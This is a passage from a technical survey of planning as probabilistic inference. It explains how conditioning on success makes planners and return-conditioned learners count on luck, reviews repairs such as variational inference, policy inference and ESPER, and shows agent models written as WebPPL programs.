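Brian Ziebart arrived at the exponential by working on the reverse problem, finding a reward that explains observed behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and many distributions over paths match its average features, such as distance travelled. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing, of these distributions, the one with the most entropy. When outcomes are certain, this makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward. If a driver takes one of two roads 88 percent of the time, the inferred difference in reward is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

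If outcomes are random, a distribution over whole paths can also change the probabilities of chance events. In his 2010 thesis, Ziebart therefore developed maximum causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far and keeps those probabilities fixed. Levine shows that this is equivalent to fitting a policy to the exponentiated-reward posterior with the dynamics held fixed. Ziebart's model has no optimality variables and uses the exponentiated reward directly as a weight.

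Two publications in 2012 brought the idea to wider audiences. Kappen, Vicenç Gómez and Manfred Opper presented control with a KL cost as inference in a graphical model (a network of random variables). Patil notes that this gives another derivation of path integral control and allows standard inference algorithms to solve the control problem. In cognitive science, Matthew Botvinick and Marc Toussaint's review *Planning as inference* discussed the idea as a hypothesis about how the brain plans.

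### Neural networks and a common account

Exact messages need an entry for every state, which is impossible for a robot with camera images as input. Soft Q-learning (2017) instead trains a neural network to approximate Q. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards the reward plus the largest Q in the next state, while the soft version uses the reward plus the next state's soft value. Choosing actions in proportion to exp(Q) was already a common way to explore, but earlier methods kept the hard maximum when learning Q, so, as Levine points out, they did not optimise the maximum-entropy objective. With continuous actions, the soft value's sum over actions becomes an integral that is hard to compute, and sampling an action is also difficult. Soft actor-critic (2018) trains a separate policy network that makes sampling easy.

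In a 2018 tutorial, Levine derived these methods from a single model and argued that Todorov, Ziebart and Kappen had all used essentially the same framework and objective. The random horizon does not fit this account. Levine separately discussed methods that use the return as a likelihood, and objected that they do not correspond directly to a well-defined probabilistic model. That objection does not apply to Toussaint and Storkey's model, which anyone can simulate. Wu and Khardon also treat planning with an exponentiated reward as a slightly different problem.

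Wu and Khardon also separate planners that adjust the policy to make success probable from those that condition on success and infer the actions. They tested both on problems from six domains of a planning competition, using belief propagation, an approximate form of message passing. Adjusting the policy worked better, but that planner was an established competition system with its own gradient search, so the test did not isolate the principle. With mean field, a cruder approximation, the two did not differ significantly. Work from 2024 onwards examines which type of inference planning requires.

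| Work | Condition | Likelihood | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, 1988 | A yes-or-no utility event | Linear in utility | Compare the probability of "yes" across decisions |
| Dayan and Hinton, 1997 | Reward | Proportional to reward | EM on the policy |
| Attias, 2003 | Goal state within a fixed horizon | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Posterior over actions |
| Kappen, 2005 | Low cost along the path | exp(−cost/λ) | Average over uncontrolled paths |
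| Todorov, 2006 | Low cost in every state | exp(−cost) | Linear equation for z |
| Toussaint and Storkey, 2006 | One reward event at a random horizon | Linear in reward | EM on the policy |
| Ziebart, 2010 | Observed behaviour | exp(reward), with the reward learned | Maximum causal entropy |
| Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2012 | Low cost along the path | exp(−cost) | Graphical-model algorithms |
| Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, 2017–2018 | Optimality at every step | exp(reward/α) | Approximate soft values from neural networks |

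## Why does conditioning on success make a planner count on luck?

A courier can park in a garage, which always gives a reward of −1, or on the street. Half of the time, street parking is free, for a reward of 0. The other half of the time, a tow truck takes the van and the reward is −10. The street's average reward is −5, so the garage is better.

Conditioning on exponentiated rewards gives the opposite answer. At temperature 1, the garage has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.368, and the street has a weight of 0.5 · exp(0) + 0.5 · exp(−10), or 0.500. With equal priors, the street's posterior probability is 0.500/0.868, or 0.58. Exponentiating the average reward instead would give the street a weight of exp(−5) and a posterior probability of 0.02.

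### The posterior changes the odds

Conditioning revises the probability of everything uncertain in the model, including both the courier's choice and whether the tow truck comes. If the courier parked on the street and the optimality variable is "yes", the probability that no truck came rises from 0.5 to 0.99995. The courier's average reward under the posterior is −0.42. But a real courier who draws a parking place from the posterior still meets the truck on half of the visits to the street, and gets −3.30 on average.

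In longer problems, this happens at every step of the backward recursion. The message for an action now has to average over the possible next states, and its logarithm becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[ exp( V(s′) / α ) ]

where E is the average over the next state s′. Ordinary planning uses the plain average, E[V(s′)]. In the average of exponentials, the best outcomes carry most of the weight. Levine warns that an agent that follows these values may take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward.

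The street's value under this formula is −0.69. If a tow cost 1,000 instead of 10, the street's average reward would fall to −500, but its value under the formula would fall by less than 0.0001.

Levine explains that the exact posterior treats the agent as if it could change the world's dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. The controller in Todorov's linearly solvable problems can do this, so the calculation is correct there, but the courier cannot influence the truck. Lowering the probability of a tow from one half to almost zero has a KL penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, which accounts for nearly all of the street's value. The penalty depends on how probable the good outcome was, and hardly at all on how bad the other outcome is.

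Lowering the temperature makes this worse, because it moves the policy towards the action with the best possible outcome instead of the best average.

| Temperature | Value of the street | Probability of the street | Probability if weighted by average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.88 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | −3.80 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.69 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Raising the temperature brings the street's value close to its true average of −5, but also makes the choice close to a coin toss.

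Conditioning on success does not always make a planner count on luck. A courier who conditions on the success of a single delivery, which has probability 0.9 by the stairs and 0.5 by the lift, still ranks the two routes correctly, because each route's weight is its probability of success, which is also its expected reward. Toussaint and Storkey's random-horizon model avoids this fault for the same reason, since its likelihood is linear in the reward.

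### Holding the world fixed

The usual repair lets inference change the courier's choice but not the truck's behaviour. It relies on variational inference, which searches a chosen family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Levine builds every member of the family from the true starting distribution, the true transitions and a policy that is free to vary:

q(trajectory) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

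The true transition probabilities appear both in q and in the unnormalised posterior, so they cancel when we compare the two. Apart from a constant for the action prior, this leaves a lower bound on the log probability of success:

log p(all O = 1) ≥ average of [ return / α − Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Multiplying the right-hand side by α gives the maximum-entropy objective again, but the average now runs over the real chance events. The recursion for Q becomes

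Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

while the formulas for V and π stay the same. The street's value is now −5 and its probability is 0.02. A courier who follows this policy gets −1.07 on average, compared with −3.30 under the exact posterior.

When outcomes are random, the repaired policy no longer reproduces the posterior. In the parking problem, even the best policy in the family has a KL divergence of 0.84 nats from the posterior. Levine admits that abandoning exact inference is "a bit unsatisfying", but shows that the result is still a recognised form of approximate inference. The same method can restrict the policy in other ways, for example by making it use only what a robot's sensors can detect.

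This repair works only with soft factors. Suppose the courier imposes a hard condition that the parcel arrives, and every route sometimes fails. Every policy then has some probability of failure under the true dynamics, but the posterior gives failure zero probability. The KL divergence is therefore infinite for every policy and can't be used to compare routes.

### Planning as its own type of inference

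"Inference" can mean several different calculations, and researchers who write about planning as inference do not all use the same one. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, put the options into a single formula. Each type of inference looks for the distribution q over states and actions that maximises

(1/λ) · [ average of (log transition probabilities + λ · return) + entropy term ]

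The number λ acts as the inverse of the temperature. Only the entropy term differs between types.

| Type of inference | What it computes | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The total weight of all trajectories | Entropy of states and actions together |
| Planning | The average weight under the best policy | Entropy of each next state, given the current state and action |
| Marginal MAP | The average weight under the best fixed sequence of actions | The marginal term minus the entropy of the action sequence |
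| MAP | The single trajectory with the most weight | Zero |

MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the most probable value under the posterior. Marginal inference counts the entropy of the actions, so it scores a policy higher for being random. Planning inference leaves out the entropy of the actions and keeps only the entropy that comes from the environment.

Unlike planning, marginal MAP fixes every action in advance, so the agent can't react to what it observes. Suppose a building has two lifts, each equally likely to be the one that is out of order, and a sign in the lobby shows which one works. A courier who reads the sign always delivers in time. Marginal MAP has to fix the choice of lift before the courier sees the sign, so it puts the courier's probability of success at only 0.5. A planner that uses marginal MAP would therefore choose a bicycle messenger who succeeds with probability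 0.7. It is too pessimistic about the courier because it ignores the ability to adapt. When the dynamics are deterministic, the agent has nothing to react to, so planning, marginal MAP and MAP all agree.

Planning inference does not remove the optimism by itself. At λ = 1, it still parks on the street, as do MAP and marginal MAP. It switches to the garage when λ falls below about 0.69. To show what happens in general, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues rewrite the planning objective as

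average return under q − (1/λ) · (KL divergence of q's dynamics from the true dynamics)

As λ approaches zero, the penalty for any departure from the true dynamics grows without bound. The best q must therefore use the true dynamics, and the objective becomes the ordinary expected return. In this limit, the problem is a textbook linear program for solving Markov decision processes. Adding an entropy bonus for the policy before taking the limit gives Levine's repaired objective. Here the limit enforces the true dynamics, which Levine instead imposes as a restriction.

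Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also show that marginal inference is equivalent to setting the weight of the entropy bonus to exactly 1/λ. This explains the temperature table. In the exact posterior, one number controls both how random the policy is and how much risk it seeks, so reducing one increases the other. The repair lets a designer set them separately.

To test planning inference on larger problems, the team developed value belief propagation, an approximate message-passing method. They generated 5,000 small problems with random dynamics and an all-or-nothing reward at the last step. The approximate method chose better actions than exact versions of the other types of inference when the dynamics were highly random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. The team also tested the method on the six competition domains Wu and Khardon had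 used to compare planners. It was competitive with the best existing planners on the four nearly deterministic domains, and it clearly outperformed a strong planner based on marginal MAP on the two with more randomness.

In another test, an agent could reduce its need to react to events only by accepting a lower reward. Value belief propagation kept that need at its maximum and earned a reward of 1, while the marginal MAP planner reduced it and earned 0.33.

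These experiments mainly measure how much a planner loses by failing to react, rather than by counting on luck. With an all-or-nothing reward, the ranking of policies depends only on their probability of success, whatever the value of λ, so a risk-seeking criterion does no harm. In the competition domains, the marginal MAP planner already used plain expected rewards.

### A posterior over whole policies

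Another solution is to change what the planner infers. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, treats the whole policy as the unknown and gives each deterministic policy a weight equal to the exponential of its expected return:

p(policy) ∝ exp( expected return of the policy )

The calculation averages the return over chance first and then exponentiates, so a lucky outcome is weighted only by its probability. In the parking problem, the two policies have expected returns of −1 and −5, and the street, which has the return of −5, gets probability 0.02. For any single decision like this one, the maximum-entropy objective gives the same result. The difference from the exact posterior is sometimes small. With a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, Tolpin's formula gives the stairs a probability of 0.60, and exact conditioning gives 0.58.

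Policy inference and the maximum-entropy objective give different answers when an agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and has an equal chance of ending the task or returning the agent to the same choice. The two deterministic policies have returns of 1 and 0, so the posterior gives the rewarded action a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The maximum-entropy policy takes that action with probability 0.55, because each return to the choice lets it act randomly again and collect another entropy bonus. A deterministic policy drawn from the posterior makes the same choice on every visit, and this commitment, not luck, explains the gap between the two probabilities.

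However, the algorithm can reintroduce the bias toward luck. The return of one simulated run is an unbiased estimate of the expected return, but the exponential of that estimate averages to E[exp(return)], which is the optimistic weight again. Tolpin uses a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which copies runs with high weights, and in a random world those runs may just have been lucky.

Tolpin solves this by sharing the randomness between runs. If two runs take the same action in the same state on the same visit, they move to the same next state, so differences in weight reflect differences in policy. In a slippery grid world with a swamp next to the starting cell, the agent with shared randomness mostly steps away from the swamp before heading for the goal. With independent randomness, it often takes the shortest path, where it can slip into the swamp.

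Tolpin compared policy inference with soft actor-critic in several domains to test how the two objectives behave, not which is better. Each method was trained 25 times per domain. In blackjack, where the best possible policy has an average return of −0.06, policy inference averaged −0.19 and soft actor-critic with an entropy weight of 1 averaged −0.32. Multiplying the rewards by 100 raised policy inference's average return to −0.12. The equivalent change for soft actor-critic, reducing the entropy weight to 0.01, raised its average return to −0.08.

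Policy inference did worse in Triangle Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tyre on its way to a goal and only some locations have a spare. On the four instances Tolpin reports, it reached the goal with probabilities of 0.47, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.22, compared with 0.58, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.28 for soft actor-critic. Dividing the rewards by five raised policy inference's success rates to about those of soft actor-critic.

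Tolpin attributes the poor results with the original rewards to a sharply peaked posterior. But a sharper posterior puts more weight on policies with high expected returns, so sampling from it exactly should have improved the results, which suggests that the approximation caused the problem. The agent also draws a new action from a trained network at each step instead of following one sampled policy, so it loses some of the commitment that distinguishes the theory.

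Removing luck from the weights does not make an agent cautious, because expected return is a risk-neutral objective. In a domain where a student chooses courses, the returns from policy inference had heavier tails than those from soft actor-critic. On the first instance, the worst 5 percent of trajectories had an average return of −175.7 under policy inference and −97.1 under soft actor-critic.

### Optimism in active inference

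Active inference began in neuroscience as a theory of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent scores a plan by its expected free energy, which combines a preference over outcomes with the information the agent expects to gain. The preference works like an exponentiated reward, so planners that infer actions from a model with such preferences can be optimistic in the same way. Three papers from 2026 address this optimism.

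Nuijten and colleagues call the problem "optimistic inference" and add the entropy correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. In a grid world where an agent with a narrow field of view has to find a key and unlock a door, the correction increased the success rate from 4 to 89 percent. Adding terms that reward information made no further difference.

The correction did not help in a second maze, where one of two goals was right and the agent could visit a cue to learn which. The uncorrected planner always took a safe option with a reward of 0.33, while the corrected planner averaged 0.18. The corrected planner reached the right goal in 17 percent of episodes and took the safe option in 64 percent. Given that average, nearly all the other episodes must have ended at the wrong goal, with a reward of −1. With the information terms, the agent always visited the cue and earned the full reward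 of 1.

A risk-seeking criterion may explain why the corrected planner sometimes gambled. At temperature 1, an even bet between 1 and −1 has a value of 0.43 under the average of exponentials, more than the safe option's 0.33, although the bet's true average is zero. The entropy correction removes the credit for random actions but keeps this average of exponentials.

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) separate the planning correction from the terms that reward information. They write that this correction turns the problem into maximising expected reward. The derivation by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues shows that maximising expected reward also requires the true dynamics, either imposed as a restriction or reached through the limit of λ.

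In the experiments, the planning correction alone had small effects. On a frozen lake with hidden holes, the success rate was 51.9 percent without it and 54.5 percent with it, a difference within the margin of error. In a cave with hidden pits and a monster, the rate rose from 1.2 to 5.5 percent. The full method, which includes the information terms, reached 95.9 percent on the lake and 40.7 percent in the cave.

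Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, hold the transitions fixed and let only the actions vary. They argue that an agent cannot control the noise in its environment or learn it by planning, so its beliefs about transitions during planning have to be those of its model.

The agent learns a neural-network model from scratch. By its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright for 75 percent of the steps and a pole on a cart upright for 89 percent, more than any other method tested. Without the information terms, it failed to reach the goal in that episode on three of the four tasks. Both versions use the same model and planner, so comparing them shows the benefit of seeking information, not of fixing the transitions.

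### Learning from lucky trajectories

The same optimism appears in agents that have no explicit model of the world. Decision Transformer (2021) trains a neural network on recorded trajectories to predict each action from the current state and the return that followed. When a user specifies a high return, the network produces the actions that usually came before such returns, which amounts to conditioning on success with a posterior learned from data.

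*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how conditioning on success fails in a small gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average rewards. The recorded data contain each action equally often. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half of the time, but its average is −2.5. Among the trajectories with a reward of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A network that imitates these trajectories gets an average reward of 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5), or −0.17. More data does not help, because the network has correctly learned how often each action was taken when the reward was 1, not which action has the highest average reward.

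The safe action can even disappear from the selected trajectories. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action yields a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 10. Conditioning on the highest return in the data selects only the gamble, even though its average reward is 1.

One way to describe the mistake is to split a return into skill and luck, as Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, do. Without discounting, their formula is

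return = average return from the start + effect of the agent's actions + effect of chance

In the parking problem, a courier who chooses by coin toss has an average return of −3. Choosing the street lowers the expected return by 2, to −5. If no truck comes, luck adds 5, so the return is −3 − 2 + 5 = 0. A method that selects high returns would copy the choice of the street, even though that choice lowered the expected return.

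Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if the policy trained to reach it always does so. They prove that, with unlimited data, conditioning on a goal is safe in this sense exactly when it does not change the probability of any next state given the history so far.

The proof compares the distribution of successful trajectories with the distribution the trained policy produces when it acts. The policy copies the action probabilities of the successful trajectories, but outcomes follow the environment's real transition probabilities. If the successful trajectories have those same transition probabilities, the policy reproduces their distribution and always reaches the goal. Otherwise, the agent encounters outcomes that the selection filtered out. Paster and colleagues also prove the converse. The transition probabilities always match in deterministic environments, which helps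 explain why the problem went unnoticed in standard benchmarks.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a quantity that contains no luck:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. Training rewards labels that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises labels that help to predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network learns the average return of each cluster.
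3. The policy learns to predict actions from the current state and this average.

In the gambling task, each cluster could contain the trajectories that took the same action. The highest average return of any cluster is then 1, and conditioning on that average selects the safe action.

The team tested ESPER on the gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on the number puzzle 2048. They compared it with Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns action values from recorded data. The highest possible expected score in each task is 1.

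| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's gambling score is consistent with the predicted −0.17, given a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs. But Decision Transformer beat CQL at Connect Four even though CQL estimates expected returns, so performance depends on more than avoiding a reliance on luck. The team also designed the tasks to be random, so the results show that counting on luck can be a serious problem, but not how common the problem is in practice.

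Yang and colleagues criticise ESPER for not accounting for random rewards. They add that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that average then mixes them. Their method conditions on a learned summary of the future, which must carry no information about upcoming rewards or states beyond what the history and current action already provide. It draws many possible summaries, estimates the expected return of each and conditions on the one with the highest. They report that the method performs much better than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

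## How are agents and their tasks written as probabilistic programs?

Changing a single line of a program can make its planner assume good luck. This happens when the line scores one sampled outcome instead of the average over all the outcomes the program could have drawn.

Many agent programs follow a pattern from the language Church, which Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues introduced in *Church* (2008). Church adds random choices to Lisp. Its main procedure, `query`, takes a program and a condition, and returns a sample of the program's output given that the condition holds. The simplest version of `query` is a short Church program that does rejection sampling. Because `query` is an ordinary procedure, a programmer can put one `query` inside another.

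The Church paper includes a small planning problem, the red-light game, based on the random-horizon model of Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey. At each step a player goes or stops. Going moves the player one place forward, but going on red sends the player back to the start with probability 0.7. The game can end after any step, and the player succeeds if they are past position 5 when it ends. Conditioned on success, the player is most likely to go on red near the start, where there is little to lose, and less likely to do so close to the goal line. This pattern is sensible, but every probability in the plot lies between 0.35 and 0.65 because a single success is weak evidence about what to do, as with the courier who conditions on one delivery.

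### An agent in a few lines

WebPPL, the language the courier's errand was written in, has the same structure. The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016) uses it to build agents step by step. One of the first examples is a man choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal has a utility of −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05.

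```
var kitchens = {
  french: Categorical({vs: [-10, 6, 8], ps: [0.05, 0.9, 0.05]}),
  italian: Categorical({vs: [-10, 6, 8], ps: [0.2, 0.6, 0.2]})
}

var meal = function(restaurant) {
  return sample(kitchens[restaurant])
}

var averagingAgent = function() {
  var restaurant = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french'])
  var expectedUtility = expectation(Infer({method: 'enumerate'}, function() {
    return meal(restaurant)
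  }))
  factor(expectedUtility)
  return restaurant
}

var luckyAgent = function() {
  var restaurant = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french'])
  factor(meal(restaurant))
  return restaurant
}
```

The first agent is the one in the book. Its inner `Infer` computes the full distribution of meals, `expectation` averages their utilities, and `factor` then exponentiates the average. The expected utilities are 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so the agent chooses French with probability 0.89.

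The second agent draws one meal and scores it. This is the planner that assumes good luck, because the spectacular meals dominate its average of exponentials. It chooses Italian with probability 0.62. The difference between the two agents isn't obvious from the syntax, since both versions run and both look like a preference for good meals.

### Several decisions in a row

For a sequence of decisions, the agent needs to know what it will do later. The program can find out by calling itself:

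```
var act = function(state) {
  return Infer({method: 'enumerate'}, function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actionsIn(state))
    var expectedReturn = expectation(Infer({method: 'enumerate'}, function() {
      return simulate(state, action)
    }))
    factor(expectedReturn / temperature)
    return action
  })
}

var simulate = function(state, action) {
  var next = transition(state, action)
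  var later = isFinal(next) ? 0 : simulate(next, sample(act(next)))
  return reward(state, action) + later
}
```

To score an action, `act` simulates the rest of the task. At every later state, `simulate` draws the next action from `act`, so the agent expects its later choices to be as noisy as its current one.

This agent differs slightly from the maximum-entropy agent because it averages returns and adds no entropy bonus. At the fork, one street has a return of −1, and a square leads to three lanes with a return of −2 each. The agent values the square at −2 regardless of the number of lanes, so it takes the street with probability 0.73 at temperature 1.

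Evans and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show what the recursion adds. A win is worth 10, a loss −10 and anything else 0. Without the recursion, a player scores only the board right after its own move. It finds a winning move almost every time, but if no move wins immediately, every move scores 0 and it chooses at random, even when the opponent is about to complete a line. With the recursion, the player simulates the game to the end, using the same decision rule for the opponent, so it can identify moves that lead to a loss.

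### What the agent cannot see

An agent often has to act without knowing the full state. In that case, the program keeps a belief, which is a distribution over possible states, and conditions it on each observation. It scores an action by averaging over both the states in the belief and the action's random outcomes.

An agent's action must not depend on anything hidden from it. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Anna tosses a coin and Bob guesses the result without seeing it. If the program lets Bob's guess branch on the coin, he wins every time, though no real strategy can win more than half of the games on average. The paper's language, pBLIMP, prevents this by dividing variables into observable and unobservable ones and letting an ordinary `if` read only the observable ones. A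 separate statement, `infer`, branches on how probable a hidden fact is given the observations so far.

In the main example, a patient has a disease with probability 0.9. Each round of medicine cures it with probability 0.25, and a test then gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. The doctor stops treatment once the probability of disease is no higher than some threshold q. Suppose q is 0.05. After one round of medicine and a negative test, the probability of disease is 0.099, so treatment continues. A second round and a second negative test reduce it to 0.004, so treatment stops.

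Most probabilistic languages condition on one fixed observation, but a planner has to evaluate a strategy before the test results are known. At each observation, pBLIMP therefore splits into one branch per possible result, weighted by its probability. Gürtler and Kaminski use this branching to prove that the doctor discharges a sick patient with probability at most q, even though the treatment loop has no fixed length.

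### Biased agents

The temperature gives an agent random errors, but many human errors are systematic. Evans and colleagues give the example of a smoker who knows the risks, wants to quit and still smokes every day. Neither false beliefs nor random noise explains this well.

One of their remedies is hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d days away by 1 + kd. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort and earns a reward of 22 a day later, and each day of waiting subtracts 1. With k = 1, doing the task today is worth −10 + 22/2, or 1. Doing it tomorrow is worth −1 − 10/2 + 22/3, or about 1.33. The agent decides to do it tomorrow, faces the same comparison the next day, and keeps waiting until the deadline. An agent without discounting does the task today, because it values that at 12 and doing it tomorrow at 11.

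In the program, the discounting agent tracks an extra number, the delay, and uses it to discount rewards when it simulates the future. A "naive" agent keeps counting the delay when it simulates its later choices, so it wrongly expects its future self to share its present preferences. A "sophisticated" agent resets the delay to zero for each later choice and so predicts its own procrastination. With these numbers, it never waits more than a day. It predicts that if it doesn't work now, it may not start for two days, and a two-day delay is worth only 0.67.

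The other main bias the book models is myopia, in which the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. A full description of an agent then consists of a utility function, a noise level, an initial belief, a discount rate, a naive or sophisticated type, and a planning limit. These are all ordinary variables in a program, so an observer can put a prior on any of them.

### Agents that reason about other agents

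In the game where Alice and Bob hope to meet in one of two bars, Alice's program draws her bar from her habits, draws Bob's bar from Bob's program, and conditions on the two bars being the same. Bob's program can do the same with Alice's. This is nested inference, because the program has to finish one inference to carry out another.

As written, the two programs would call each other forever, so Evans and colleagues add a depth counter. When the counter runs out, Bob ignores Alice and picks the popular bar with probability 0.55. Each level of reasoning above that multiplies the odds of choosing the popular bar by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Each unit of Alice's depth adds two levels, one for Bob and one for her.

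| Alice's depth | Probability of the popular bar | Inferences without stored results | Inferences with stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

The amount of computation grows so fast because each program considers two bars for its own agent and runs the other agent's program once for each, so each level requires twice as many inferences as the one above it. Here the inner question is always the same, so the computer can store the answer and reuse it. But if Bob's choice depended on where Alice was standing and what she had seen, the inner question would rarely repeat and storing answers would help little. The number of runs also multiplies with each level when the programs use sampling. With 1,000 runs at each of three nested levels, the computer must do a billion runs at the lowest level.

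Tolpin and Dobkin, who consider Alice's conditioning irrational, also describe a version with rewards. Alice gets a small extra reward, about 0.2, for choosing the popular bar, which reproduces her habit of going there 55 percent of the time. Meeting Bob adds another reward, multiplied by the probability that he is there. If the reward for meeting him is 10, she picks the popular bar with probability 0.77, without any deeper reasoning. The programmer can now set the strength of her wish to meet him as a number. Tolpin and Dobkin prefer to drop rewards and condition on a whole distribution.

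They also warn against a shortcut that avoids the extra computation of nesting by drawing a single choice from the inner program and treating it as known. Suppose Alice has no preference between the bars but wants to avoid Bob. Her best plan is always to go to the unpopular bar, where she avoids him 55 percent of the time. With the shortcut, each run draws Bob's bar first and then gives Alice the other one. In the posterior, she goes to the unpopular bar with probability 0.55 and always avoids him, a prediction that relies on luck as in the tow truck example. If she actually chose this way, she would avoid him only 50.5 percent of the time.

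### Running the program backwards

An observer can use an agent program to work out what someone wants. In the Probabilistic Models of Cognition textbook, Sally presses a button on a vending machine and the observer infers her goal:

```
var goalPosterior = Infer({method: 'enumerate'}, function() {
  var goal = uniformDraw(['bagel', 'cookie'])
  observe(chooseAction(goal), 'b')
  return goal
})
```

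Here `chooseAction` is the earlier program in which Sally conditions on getting what she wants, and `observe` weights each run by the probability that she would press button b. This is inverse planning, which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* as inverting a decision-making process to get a posterior over utility functions.

Suppose button a gives a bagel with probability 0.9 and a cookie with probability 0.1, while button b gives either with equal probability. If Sally presses b, the observer should conclude that she probably wants a cookie, even though b favours neither food. If she wanted a cookie, she would press b with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. If she wanted a bagel, she would press b with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36. The posterior probability that she wants a cookie is therefore 0.70.

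Merging the two inferences would lose this result. A single program that draws a goal and a button, then conditions on "the machine gave what she wanted" and "she pressed b", gives the cookie a probability of 0.5. The nested program normalises Sally's choice separately for each goal, so its result also depends on the button she didn't press. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) identifies this normalisation as the reason conditioning combines badly with other operations.

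The observer can also infer what Sally knows. Suppose both buttons work, with b giving a cookie nine times in ten. Sally says she wants a cookie and presses a. She would press a with probability 0.1 if she knew how the machine worked, and with probability 0.5 if she had no idea. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she knows how the machine works falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

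The accuracy of these inferences depends on the agent model. Evans and colleagues test this with a person who has ten days to do a task and does it on the last day. They compare two observers who infer the task's reward and the agent's noise day by day. One assumes that the agent doesn't discount, while the other also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting. With the costs and reward of the earlier example and a temperature of 1, an agent without discounting would wait nine days in a row with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. The first observer can therefore explain the delay only by a small reward or a lot of noise, and either would make it surprising that the person does the task at all. The second can explain both the delay and the work on the last day.

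A model that considers every path is too slow for modelling people and vehicles moving through real spaces. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, 2017) instead uses randomised path-planning algorithms as the agent model. Such a planner can easily produce a path, but there is no practical formula for the probability that it would produce the path someone actually took. The usual `observe` needs that probability, so the paper replaces it with two sampling methods that do not need it, one of which can use estimates from a neural network.

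### Searching for a policy inside a program

The agents so far compute a new posterior whenever they act. In *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (2016), van de Meent, Paige and colleagues instead write the policy as a program with adjustable parameters and learn those parameters in advance.

The first test problem is the Canadian traveller problem, in which bad weather has closed some roads and a driver finds out which ones only on reaching each junction. The policy program searches the road network systematically, never takes the same road twice, and learns a preference for each road. At a junction, the driver takes the open, untried road with the highest preference. The program ends by subtracting the distance travelled from the log weight of the run. After learning, the driver follows the shortest path if every road is open and tries more detours as more roads close.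 The other two problems are RockSample, a standard test in which a rover chooses which rocks to examine and collect, and one modelled on the guessing game Guess Who.

The learning method starts from variational inference. Let p be the prior over policy parameters and q an adjustable distribution of the same form. A lower bound on the log of the average weight is

average under q of [ return + log(p/q) ]

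If p and q are the same at the start of a step, the logarithm is zero, and the slope of the bound equals the slope of the expected return. The method takes one step up this slope, makes the new q the prior, and repeats. Van de Meent and colleagues show that this is equivalent to REINFORCE, which makes choices more probable in proportion to the return that followed them.

Maximising the average exponentiated return can favour a choice that counts on luck, so it differs from maximising the expected return, although the paper describes the two as equivalent. In the parking problem, for example, street parking has the higher average exponentiated return but the lower average reward. The algorithm is still sound, because resetting the prior after every step makes it follow the expected return instead of the average exponentiated return.

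The method has to handle runs that make different random choices. For example, a driver who never reaches a junction doesn't need a preference for the roads beyond it. The program draws each preference only when the driver needs it, and the method estimates each slope only from the runs in which that preference was drawn. The programmer also labels the policy parameters so that the method can distinguish them from the random draws that represent weather.

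### Programs as descriptions of planning problems

Planning software usually reads problems written in a special language. In PDDL, for example, the user lists the conditions and effects of every action, and RDDL adds probabilities. *Probabilistic Programs as an Action Description Language* (Brafman, Tolpin and Wertheim, 2023) argues that ordinary programming languages with random choices would work better, since programmers already know them and they have loops, local variables and data structures.

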